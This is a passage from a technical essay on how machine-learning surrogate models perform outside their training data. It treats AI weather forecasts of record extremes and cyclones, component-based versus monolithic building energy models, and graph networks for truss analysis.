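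$$\mathbb{E}[P\mid P+C=y]=\frac{y}{2}$$

because the two parts have the same distribution and contribute equally on average. When the outcome is 4, the perfect forecast averages 2, and when the outcome is 6, it averages 3. If the old record is 3, a day that breaks it by 1 comes with an average shortfall of 2, and a day that breaks it by 3 comes with a shortfall of 3. Yet the forecast has no bias. On days when it predicts 2, the outcome averages 2.

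Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes also favours exaggeration. Doubling every perfect forecast would give an average forecast of 4 on days with an outcome of 4. The doubled forecasts would have a mean squared error of 2 on those days, compared with 4.5 for the perfect forecasts. Over all days, though, their error would be 2, compared with 1 for the perfect forecasts. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

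GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi give a single forecast for each case, and training for a small average error pushes that forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Two studies from October 2026 therefore dispute the conclusion about extrapolation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) both argue that even an ideal forecast of the mean would show a growing shortfall on observed records.

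This explains the shortfall, but not why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, and its forecast also has a chaotic part. In the example, that forecast would be $P$ plus a random number unrelated to $C$, so it would also average 2 when the outcome is 4, with a mean squared error of 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated the dilemma. They repeated the test on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still more accurate.

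Part of the explanation is the choice of reference data. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the three AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting states of its own forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of forecasts two days ahead, for the cases that were records in ERA5 in 2020.

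| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is the worst model when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0. Scoring each model against its own reference makes HRES look much better, with an error of 0.87 compared with about 1.4 for the other models. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against both references.

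The choice of reference probably doesn't fully explain HRES's advantage on heat records either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still predicted the records in HRES-fc0 better than this version did.

### Ensembles and the Brier score

Comparing probabilities avoids the mismatch between a forecast of the mean and a single simulation. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment, called members, that differ slightly in their starting states or in random numbers inside the model. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the ensemble gives a new record a probability of 20%. The Brier score measures the error of such a probability $p$:

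$$\text{BS}=(p-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the weather breaks the record and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If one in five such days brings a record, the average is 0.16. A forecaster who always said 0% would average 0.20, and one who always said 50% would average 0.25, so neither exaggeration nor understatement pays. The average also includes every case, with or without a record, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

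Wessel and colleagues used this score to compare two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also tested a corrected version of the physics ensemble, with its average and spread adjusted at each location to fit earlier observations. The last column covers lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Share of records above every member |
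|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

The last column covers only observed records, so an ensemble can do well there by predicting too many. The corrected physics ensemble did predict too many, as only 0.72 records occurred for each one expected from its probabilities. The ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for the uncorrected physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 therefore captured more records without exaggerating how common they are.

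These results use HRES-fc0 as the truth, and here too the choice of reference affects the outcome. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than WeatherNext 2 for records 72 hours ahead. Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was again better, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, but 50–52% of the station records exceeded every member of its ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

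The study defines records using the years 1979 to 2017, but the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained through 2021, so some of the 2022 records may lie within the local range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by defining records using 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022 and measured each record's depth, which is how far it went beyond the old record, in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's most extreme value. Their main score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds beyond a chosen depth, so it covers how extreme the weather becomes as well as whether it breaks the record.

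For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, their advantage was smaller, but it also grew with distance beyond the record, from 2–10% to 26–46%. For wind two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record, and the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three that had been better, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble.

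Much of the AI models' growing advantage for heat came from fewer false alarms, so it does not mean that they predict records broken by the widest margins especially well. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records went two standard deviations beyond the old one, and the physics ensemble gave such records about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified. On those 28 cases, the error of WeatherNext 2 was 18% larger than that of the physics ensemble, although selecting those cases favours an ensemble that overestimates the probability of extreme heat. The thresholds also came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics ensemble, and this may have added to the false alarms.

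### Local and global range

It is also unclear how many of these records lie outside the training range in a way that affects the model's forecasts. The definition compares each value only with earlier ones from the same place and month. A record January temperature can be far below an ordinary July one in the same cell. Similarly, 40 °C was new to the United Kingdom in July 2022 but is common in hotter countries. A model trained on global data has many examples of such values from other places or seasons. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore limit their claim to local records.

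Researchers can test whether examples from elsewhere make the difference only by changing the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that needed little enough computing power to be trained many times. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

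Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers therefore removed from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control set, they removed the same number of moments without such storms. They made two further sets by removing only the strong cyclones of the western Pacific from one and only those of the North Atlantic from the other. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly category 5.

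The networks trained on the full data and on the control set predicted the storms' development fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Selecting storms with extreme outcomes can't explain the difference between the networks, because all of them were tested on the same storms.

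Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, on weak cyclones and even on the paths of strong cyclones, which depend mostly on large-scale winds.

The networks' training data contained pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these examples did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from temperature differences between air masses. Very low pressure comes with strong winds in the tropics, but often does not elsewhere. A strong tropical cyclone therefore combined conditions that did not occur together in the training data, even though its pressure was within the global range.

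Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic still predicted that the storms in that region would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. They were usually less accurate than networks trained on the full data, but in the western Pacific they did about as well on 3 of 13 storms. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) similarly reports that a cyclone model trained only on the western North Pacific made useful predictions in five other ocean regions.

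### The 2024 rainfall in Dubai

The same distinction explains a forecast that at first looks like successful extrapolation. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data contained many storms of the same type as the Dubai storm, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They call the Dubai storm a *regional* gray swan. A *global* one would exceed every similar event anywhere in the training data. They use the term "translocation" for learning from stronger events in other places, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local ones.

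To test which of the two GraphCast relied on, the researchers trained it further on data altered so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast then predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, although it predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Removing the storms altogether would have been a cleaner test, because the altered examples pair the conditions for heavy rain with moderate rain, which teaches the model a false relation instead of only withholding the true one.

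Training on similar events is also not always enough for a model to predict extremes accurately. The researchers selected the five storms of this type with the most rain in the test years 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Some shortfall was expected because the storms were chosen for their extreme rainfall. The researchers also attribute it to the scarcity of such storms in the data and these models' tendency to smooth out small-scale features, which lowers the predicted peaks.

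Whether Dubai's rainfall was outside the training range therefore depends on how we describe it. It was nearly twice the previous maximum for Dubai, but well inside the range for storms of its type. Periodic inputs similarly brought new angles back into the range of the sine network's training data. Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may represent similar storms in different places by similar internal values, but they have not tested this.

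### Peak winds missing from the training data

Training data can lack values that have often occurred in reality. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a model trained on it sees few examples of the true speeds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 (listed as FGN) predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the peak winds, and their wind speeds stayed close to those in ERA5 even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, where the winds are stronger.

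Adding the missing values to the training data can help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. The model predicted cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model with a far finer grid. This approach works only for storms that have already happened. For storms stronger than any on record, Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both propose adding extreme events simulated with physics-based models to the training data.

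## Why one parametric model fails when a design changes structure

AI weather models always receive the same quantities on the same grid, so forecasts of new extremes test only the range condition. A new building design can also break the structure condition. When an architect adds a wing or sets back the upper storeys, the list of numbers that described every earlier design may no longer describe the new one.

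### Different buildings with identical inputs

The box and the stepped building compared earlier have the same floor area, wall area, volume and compactness, but the stepped one has more roof. Adding roof area as an input would distinguish these two buildings, but not the next pair.

Two buildings have three storeys, each 3.5 metres high. One is a rectangle of 14 by 30 metres. The other is L-shaped, a rectangle of 20 by 24 metres with a piece of 6 by 10 metres missing from a northern corner. Each has a footprint of 420 m² and a perimeter of 88 metres, so they have the same floor area (1,260 m²), outer wall area (924 m²), roof area, volume and compactness. If 30% of every façade is glass and the long side of each building faces south, the rectangle has 94.5 m² of south-facing glass and the L has 75.6 m², so the rectangle gains more heat from the winter sun.

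The monolithic model of Geyer and colleagues has an input for the share of glass in each façade, but none for the building's length, width or orientation. If the architect turns the rectangular building by 90 degrees and keeps the glass shares at 30%, no input changes, although the south-facing glass shrinks to 44.1 m². Adding the three missing inputs would fix this for rectangular buildings, but an L-shaped building has no single length and width to enter.

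Two designs can also have identical parts and differ only in how the parts connect. Suppose a four-storey building has 400 m² on each storey, with offices at 20 °C on three storeys and a cold store at 10 °C on the other. The internal floors have a U-value of 0.5 W/m²K, the roof has a U-value of 0.2 W/m²K, and it is 0 °C outside. If the cold store is on the top storey, the offices lose 2,000 watts to it and nothing through the roof. If it is on the second storey, the areas and U-values stay the same, but the offices lose 4,000 watts to it, because it has offices above and below, and another 1,600 watts through the roof.

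A longer list with separate entries for every surface would still limit how many surfaces the model could handle. The most complex test building in *Utilizing Domain Knowledge* (Chen, Singh and Geyer, 2023) has 34 wall surfaces and five roof surfaces, so three entries per wall would make 102 inputs for the walls alone. A two-storey box would leave 26 of the 34 wall slots empty, and a building with a 35th wall would not fit. The same building could also be entered in many ways, depending on the order of its walls, and the list would not record which storey each wall belongs to. Graph networks avoid these problems by taking the connections between parts of a building as part of their input. Another solution is to assemble a separate model for each design.

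### Assembling a model from components

In *Component-based machine learning for performance prediction in building design* (2018), Geyer and Singaravel proposed training one model for each kind of building part. The models' errors were as low as 3.7% for cooling and 3.9% for heating, and varied with how far the test buildings departed from the training data. Geyer and colleagues later developed the method into a system of nine small neural networks on three levels.

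The researchers start from the same 1,000 simulated boxes used to train the monolithic model. EnergyPlus must calculate the heat flow through every wall, window and roof to find a building's annual demand, and they keep these intermediate results. The boxes have two to five storeys, averaging 3.5, and each storey is one zone with four walls. The 1,000 boxes therefore supply about 3,500 examples of zones and 14,000 of walls.

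Each network then learns its own small task from these examples:

| Level | Network | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Wall | area, orientation, U-value | heat flow |
| Envelope | Window | the same, plus the share of solar heat it lets in | heat flow |
| Envelope | Ground floor; roof (two networks) | area, U-value, heat capacity | heat flow |
| Envelope | Air leakage | area, height, permeability, heat capacity | heat flow |
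| Zone | Heating; cooling (two networks) | floor area, the envelope's heat flows, heat from people and equipment | load |
| Zone | Lighting | floor area, window area, lamps, operating hours | load |
| Building | Technical systems | the loads, efficiency of boiler, heating and cooling | annual energy demand |

For a new design, the software applies the wall network once to each wall, the window network once to each window, and so on. It passes the resulting heat flows to the zone networks, and their loads to the network for the technical systems. If we follow only the walls and the heating, the calculation is

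$$q_j=f_{\text{wall}}(A_j,\phi_j,U_j),\qquad Q_z=f_{\text{heating}}\Big(A_z,\sum_{j\in z}q_j,\ldots\Big),\qquad \hat y=f_{\text{building}}\Big(\frac{1}{A}\sum_z Q_z,\ldots\Big)$$

Here $A_j$, $\phi_j$ and $U_j$ are the area, orientation and U-value of wall $j$, $A_z$ is the floor area of zone $z$, and $A$ is the floor area of the whole building. A sum can have any number of terms, so the same nine networks can handle four walls or 34. Each network still has a fixed list of inputs, but for each design the software changes how many times it uses each network and which outputs it adds together.

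The connections carry physical quantities with units. A heat flow of 300 watts means the same in a box-shaped building as in an L-shaped one, so the structure condition can hold for every component even when the building's form never occurred in training.

### The range of each component

The components of a new building can also fall within their training ranges. The boxes are 12 to 30 metres long and wide, so their roofs measure between 144 and 900 m². The stepped building described earlier has 400 m² of roof halfway up and 200 m² at the top, and the roof network was trained on many roofs of both sizes. The training data also covers the inputs for walls much more densely than those for whole buildings, because a wall has three inputs and a building has about two dozen. Dividing each of a wall's three inputs into four ranges gives 64 combinations, with over 200 of the 14,000 walls in each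 on average.

Geyer and colleagues compared the distributions of several quantities in training and in use. U-values matched exactly, because the designer sets them directly and the researchers drew them from the same range for both. Wall areas, heating and cooling loads and the final energy demand matched only approximately. A wall's area depends on the building's shape, and a load depends on everything earlier in the chain, so nobody can set these values directly.

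The stepped building shows how small mismatches arise. Its upper storeys have walls 10 metres long and 3.5 metres high, with an area of 35 m². These are just out of range, because the smallest wall in the boxes is 12 by 3 metres, or 36 m². The second storey has 600 m² of floor, with roof above 400 m² of it. At a U-value of 0.2 and a temperature difference of 20 degrees, 1,600 watts escape through this roof. In a box, the top storey has as much roof as floor, and every other storey is completely covered by the one above and loses no heat upwards. For a floor of 600 m², the roof loss in training is therefore either zero or between 1,800 and 3,000 watts. The zone network has to predict the heating load for a roof loss in the gap between these values. That is probably easy, since the heating load rises almost in proportion to the heat loss, but it is still an out-of-combination case.

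Chen and colleagues describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation. This is true of the building's form, with small exceptions like these, but not of its materials. A wall with a U-value of 0.10 is as far outside the wall network's training range as it was outside the monolithic model's.

The components also remain specific to one climate. The annual heat flow through a wall depends on the weather, but the wall network has no weather input. The same wall has a different heat flow in another city, which is a concept shift in every component at once. Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Early-stage Building Energy Optimization*, adapted a whole-building network trained on Gothenburg to other cities. In Stockholm, Seattle and Chicago, this took up to 1,600 fewer simulations than training a new network, but it helped less in Madrid and Miami, where cooling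 matters more than heating.

### The test on new building forms

Geyer and colleagues tested both kinds of model on two sets of 300 simulated buildings. The first set had random footprints, repeated on every storey. The second consisted of variations on one more complex design, in which the storeys differ and part of the roof is at an intermediate level. Insulation, glass shares and technical equipment stayed within the ranges used in training, so the test concentrated on form. The paper dates from 2021, and these results are from its 2024 revision:

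| Test buildings | Components, MAPE | Monolithic, MAPE | Components, R² | Monolithic, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random footprints | 3.76% | 5.88% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Complex design | 4.96% | 12.72% | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The monolithic model's error was about one and a half times that of the components on random footprints, and more than two and a half times on the complex design. The R² values make both models' deterioration look larger than it was, because the second test set contains only variations of the complex design, and their demands probably differ less than those of the random footprints.

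The monolithic model also underestimated the demand, which is more harmful in this field than overestimating it. Missing roof area would have this effect, because the stepped building has 600 m² of roof and a network trained on boxes will in effect use 400 m².

All of the "true" values came from EnergyPlus, the program that also produced the training data. The test therefore measures how well the components imitate the program on new forms. The close match with the office building in Munich supports the program's results for one real building, but not for the stepped designs. The researchers also chose the complex design themselves, and a different one might have contained parts that no box has, such as an atrium or a sloping glass roof.

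The choice of baseline matters more. Geyer and colleagues built the monolithic model themselves and chose its inputs by an established method, which they describe as the best available. But the component system received the area and direction of every wall and the area of every roof, while the monolithic model received neither. Some of the component system's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the division into components. A stronger baseline would have had inputs such as the total heat loss through all roofs, which can be calculated for a building of any shape.

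### A monolithic model with physical inputs

A study from KU Leuven suggests how much such inputs can achieve. In *Deep convolutional learning for general early design stage prediction models*, Singaravel, Suykens and Geyer (2019) trained networks to predict annual and peak demand for heating and cooling. They used 4,500 simulated boxes with three, five or seven storeys for training, then tested the networks on boxes with two, four and eight to thirteen storeys, 1,500 of each.

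One group of networks received the raw design parameters, such as length, width and U-values. Another received quantities calculated from them, including floor area, volume, solar gain and the heat flow through each kind of surface (U-value times area times an average temperature difference). This feature map brings many tall buildings within the training range. For example, a thirteen-storey building of 30 by 40 metres has the same floor area, 15,600 m², as a five-storey one of 52 by 60 metres.

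The researchers called a result satisfactory if R² was above 0.9 and MAPE below 15%. For peak heating, every network met this standard on four- and eight-storey buildings. On the other buildings, a simple network with one hidden layer generally needed the calculated inputs to meet it, while a network with four hidden layers met it with the raw parameters alone. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to several pairs of related inputs, also met it. But they received both the raw and the calculated inputs, so it is hard to say how much their design helped. Annual heating was harder to predict. Even on held-out box-shaped buildings of the same heights as those used in training, the network with four hidden layers had a MAPE of 16%, and the simple network with raw inputs had one of 24%.

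This is good evidence that a monolithic model can work well beyond its training data when the change is mostly in the range of the inputs. All the buildings were boxes, and the number of storeys was one of the inputs. Errors grew as the buildings exceeded the heights in training. The main structural change was in the two-storey buildings, which have no storey between the ground floor and the top floor. The networks did worse on these than on eight-storey buildings, although both are one storey away from the nearest training case. Singaravel and colleagues attribute this to the missing intermediate storey. Another possible reason is that going from three storeys to two is a larger relative change than going from seven to eight.

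### Later comparisons

Component models can lose their advantage when there is enough data. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 boxes and the same types of test building, but they predicted hourly heating load from 5 to 17 January and replaced the neural networks with boosted decision trees. When trained on at least 1% of the hourly data, both kinds of model had an R² above 0.85, and the monolithic model's was slightly higher.

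This seems to conflict with the R² of 0.71 for annual demand on the complex design. One likely explanation is that the task changed. Heating loads differ greatly between day and night and between working days and weekends. A model that captures these cycles can have a high R² even if it misjudges the differences between buildings, which an architect needs to know to compare designs.

The component system predicted better when data were scarce. At the lowest sampling rate, the monolithic model trained on only 195 hourly values and its R² fell to between 0.35 and 0.45, while the component system's stayed between 0.6 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues consider such accuracy too low for practical use, but see the trend as important. However, the component for walls and windows had more training data at the same sampling rate, about 2,730 values, because every building has many walls. This helps in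 practice when simulations take a lot of computation, since each one supplies examples of every part.

Monolithic models were more accurate than composed ones in a comparison by a group at the University of Victoria. Bhatta (2021), in *Using surrogate models to analyze the impact of geometry*, generated 38,000 residential buildings from real floor plans and described each with up to 20 numbers for its geometry and 10 for its envelope (insulation and windows). The monolithic models had an R² of about 0.993. The best composed model had an R² of 0.978, with about three times the squared error, and three other composed models ranged from 0.386 to 0.883.

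This study provides limited evidence about new structures for two reasons. First, the test buildings came from the same collection as the training buildings, so the monolithic model was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of design. Second, Bhatta divided the problem by aspect, with one model for geometry and one for the envelope, whereas Geyer and colleagues divide the building into physical parts. Each of Bhatta's component models still describes a whole building with a fixed list of parameters.

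To test a change of form directly, Li, Chen and colleagues, in *ArchEGraph* (August 2026), trained graph networks on office buildings generated by a program from parameters, then tested them on hand-designed ones. In these networks, information passes from each surface to the zone behind it. A simple version that treats glazed and opaque surfaces separately had the lowest error on the hand-designed buildings. A version that learns in a more general way which parts influence each other had been among the best on familiar kinds of building, but it lost the most accuracy on the hand-designed ones. This supports the idea that dividing a model along physical lines helps with new forms. It does not settle the dispute about monolithic models, because the only model in the comparison without a graph received only weather data.

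### Errors that pass from part to part

A chain of models can fail in ways that a single model can't, because each component uses the predictions of the ones before it. Whether the errors cancel or add up depends on how they are related. Suppose a building has 14 walls that each lose 300 watts, for a total of 4,200 watts, and the wall network is typically off by 30 watts per wall. If the errors are independent, the predicted total is typically off by $30\sqrt{14}$, or 112 watts, which is 2.7%. If the network underestimates every wall by 30 watts, the predicted total is 10% too low. Since the same network predicts all the walls, shared errors like this are likely, especially when a new design has many similar walls.

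Subtracting gains from losses can make the relative error larger. Suppose a zone loses 50 kW through its envelope and gains 40 kW from the sun, people and equipment, so the heating has to supply 10 kW. If the envelope networks underestimate the losses by 5%, the predicted need is 7.5 kW, which is 25% too low. The effect is strongest in efficient buildings, where gains cover most of the losses.

Geyer and colleagues checked the intermediate predictions against the simulation. The R² was 0.92 to 0.99 for heat flows through the envelope and 0.78 to 0.93 for zone loads. The final energy demand had an R² of 0.94, higher than for any zone load. Errors in different zones may partly cancel when the loads are added. The final demand also depends on quantities such as the boiler's efficiency, which the designer enters, so the model doesn't have to predict them.

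Chaining the components also creates a small distribution shift. The researchers train each component separately on simulated data, so the zone networks learn from correct heat flows but receive predicted ones in use. A zone network trained on predicted flows could learn to allow for typical errors, but it would then depend on one particular wall network, so engineers could no longer exchange components freely.

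The intermediate values make errors easier to find. An engineer who sees an implausible total can check which wall or zone caused it, since every value has a unit and a known physical meaning. Nabavi, Saluz and colleagues name this as an advantage of their chain of components in *HVAC System Performance Modeling Using Component-Based Machine Learning*. The chain runs from the zones through heat distribution to heat supply, and the R² of its components ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, so the weakest one is easy to identify. However, the components are random forests, so if a large new building produces heating loads above any in the training data, later components will treat those loads like the largest ones in their training data.

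Chen and colleagues observed that one component can fail completely with surprisingly little harm to the whole system. With the least data, the component for walls and windows had a negative R² on the complex building, which is worse than a constant prediction. The whole system still reached an R² of 0.63, compared with 0.39 for the monolithic model. Chen and colleagues see this as robustness against noise. It may also mean that hourly heating loads in this test depended little on the predicted flows through walls and windows. If so, the result would not apply to tasks where those flows strongly affect the prediction target.

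Accurate components can still produce a poor prediction if the rule for combining them is wrong. In one of Bhatta's composed models, the geometry part had an R² of 0.982 and the envelope part 0.973, but the combination had only 0.883. The composed model multiplied the envelope part's prediction by a factor representing the effect of geometry. This assumes that a change of shape has the same relative effect whatever the insulation.

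Suppose a building loses 50 units of heat through its walls and 50 through its roof. Doubling the wall area alone raises the total from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. Halving the roof's U-value alone lowers the original total to 75, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying the original total by both factors gives 112.5 for a building with both changes, but its walls lose 100 and its roof loses 25, for a total of 125. Adding the heat flows through each surface gives the right answer because heat losses physically add.

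### Feedback between parts

In the component system, information moves in one direction, from the envelope through the zones to the technical systems. Real heat flows also depend on what happens further along. The flow through a wall depends on the temperature of the room behind it, and that temperature depends on the flow. *Thermal Building Simulation and Computer Generation of Nodal Models* shows how a simulation represents this. This 2012 paper writes the temperatures of all zones as one system of equations, in which additional terms link the zones through conduction and air movement. For two zones with temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, a simplified form is

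$$C_1\dot T_1=a_{11}T_1+a_{12}T_2+b_1,\qquad C_2\dot T_2=a_{21}T_1+a_{22}T_2+b_2$$

where $C$ is heat capacity, a dot marks the rate of change, and $b$ stands for outside influences such as weather and heating. A one-way chain leaves out at least one of the linking terms $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$.

This does little harm when a thermostat holds every room near a known temperature, because the wall network can learn the flow for that temperature. But no thermostat fixes the temperature of an unheated atrium. Suppose the atrium lies between offices at 20 °C and outside air at 0 °C, and each of its two sides lets through 100 watts per degree of temperature difference. The atrium settles at 10 °C and the offices lose 1,000 watts to it. If its outer side instead lets through 200 watts per degree, the atrium settles at 6.7 °C and the offices lose 1,333 watts, although the office wall has not changed.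 A wall network that receives only area, orientation and U-value would predict the same flow in both cases.

Geyer and colleagues acknowledge that their chain cuts some feedback loops, but conclude from their results that this matters less than the ability to adapt to a new form. That is reasonable for offices with heating and cooling on every storey. *Physics vs. Structure* (Vasisht, Faulkner and colleagues, April 2026) also suggests that models can often do without links between zones. The benchmark compared five ways of predicting temperatures in a simulated commercial building. In most tests, nonlinear networks without these links were more accurate than linked models with built-in physical constraints, including under unfamiliar conditions. The two groups also differed in their constraints, so the result doesn't show that leaving out the links itself improved accuracy.

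How strongly zones influence each other depends on the building. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) grouped zones so that each group could have its own controller. Zones on different floors with an insulating air gap between them ended up in different groups, as did a zone that shares only one wall with the rest of the building. Four zones with large shared walls formed a single group. A designer of component models could use the same analysis to decide where to divide a building, keeping closely linked zones in one component.

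### Where a system can be divided

Chen and colleagues require that the parts recur in most designs and that general engineering knowledge describes how they fit together. Because the parts recur, data from a box-shaped building can be used to train models for an L-shaped one. A design with a sloping glass roof would need new simulations, but only of the roof.

The quantities passed between components must also include everything about the other parts of the building that affects a component's result. In an L-shaped building, one wing can shade the walls of another, which never happens in a box. The wall and window networks have no input for shade, so a shaded wall can have the same inputs as an unshaded one but a lower solar gain. This is the stepped-roof problem on a smaller scale, and the remedy is to add the missing quantity as an input to the component and simulate cases in which it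 varies.

Training the components requires intermediate values, such as the heat flow through each wall. A simulation supplies these values, but an energy meter in a real building usually records only the total energy use. A city's consumption records could therefore train a monolithic model but not a wall network.

Geyer and colleagues have not tested the method on electric circuits, mechanical systems with several moving bodies, or load-bearing structures, but they expect it to work there, depending on how many feedback loops the systems have and how important those loops are. Some of these systems have strong loops, such as the many building frames in which the load on each beam depends on the stiffness of the others. Predicting a car's drag part by part is harder still, because the shape of the front changes the flow of air around the rear, and a model of the rear alone would need a description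 of that entire flow as its input.

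## Models that take any graph or shape as input

Engineers who cannot divide a car's drag among its parts can give a model the whole shape instead. Graph networks, point-cloud networks and neural operators accept designs with any number of parts or any surface. They train directly on the final results, so unlike the component-based building models, they don't need intermediate values such as the heat flow through each wall.

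A graph network takes a design as input in the form of nodes joined by edges, and a point-cloud network takes points sampled from a surface. A neural operator maps one function over space to another. For example, its input can be the distance from each point in space to a car's surface, and its output can be the air pressure around the car.

### One round of message passing

A truss is a frame of straight bars that meet at joints. As a graph, its joints are nodes and its bars are edges. Each joint starts with some numbers, such as its position and load, and message passing updates these numbers in rounds. In the form that Xu and colleagues study, round $k$ computes

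$$h_u^{(k)}=\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\text{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\,h_v^{(k-1)},\,w_{vu}\big)$$

Here $h_u$ stands for the numbers at joint $u$, $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of joints that share a bar with $u$, and $w_{vu}$ describes the bar between $v$ and $u$. The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and every joint uses the same one.

A triangular truss has joints A, B and C, with a load of 10 at C. To keep the arithmetic simple, each joint holds only its load, and the learned function is $0.2h_u+0.5h_v$, where $h_u$ is the value of the joint being updated and $h_v$ is the value of a neighbour. B and C contribute 0 and 5 to A, so A's new value is 5. B's new value is also 5. A and B each contribute 2 to C, so C's new value is 4.

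The same function still applies when a fourth joint, D, is attached with bars to B and C. C now has three neighbours instead of two, so its new value is 6. D gets 5, and A and B still get 5. If the second round uses the same function, A gets 7.5, compared with 6.5 in the triangle, because C's value has changed. Information about D has therefore reached A in two rounds, although no bar joins them.

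Since the sum can have any number of terms in any order, the limits of a fixed input list no longer apply.

### Truss surrogates

Whalen and Mueller (2021), in *Towards Reusable Surrogate Models*, trained a graph network to predict how far each joint of a loaded truss moves. The input for each joint is six numbers: two coordinates, two markers for supports and two for loads. After seven rounds of message passing, the network outputs each joint's horizontal and vertical displacement.

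The researchers simulated five families of flat trusses with the same outline and five to nine bars along the top. On the family with seven top bars, the graph network's average error was 0.049 cm, while the largest displacement in a truss averaged 0.56 cm. Random forests given a fixed-length list of joint coordinates did almost as well, with an error of 0.053 cm. But the graph network could also train on all five families together, which the forests could not do because the length of the list differs between families. After this training, its error stayed below 0.1 cm on every family, and on three of them it was lower than after training on that family alone.

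When the training data didn't include a family, the error on that family was on average 76% higher than when it did. Predictions were worse for the families with five and nine top bars than for those in between.

The network could process the unfamiliar trusses without modification, so the input format was not the obstacle. Whalen and Mueller point out that interpolation and extrapolation are not well defined when the input can be any truss, because there is no list of parameters that each have a minimum and a maximum. But the network applies the same function at every joint, and that function's inputs are numbers from neighbouring joints, which do have a range in the training data. Nine bars along the same outline are shorter on average than eight, so the distances between neighbouring joints may fall outside that range.

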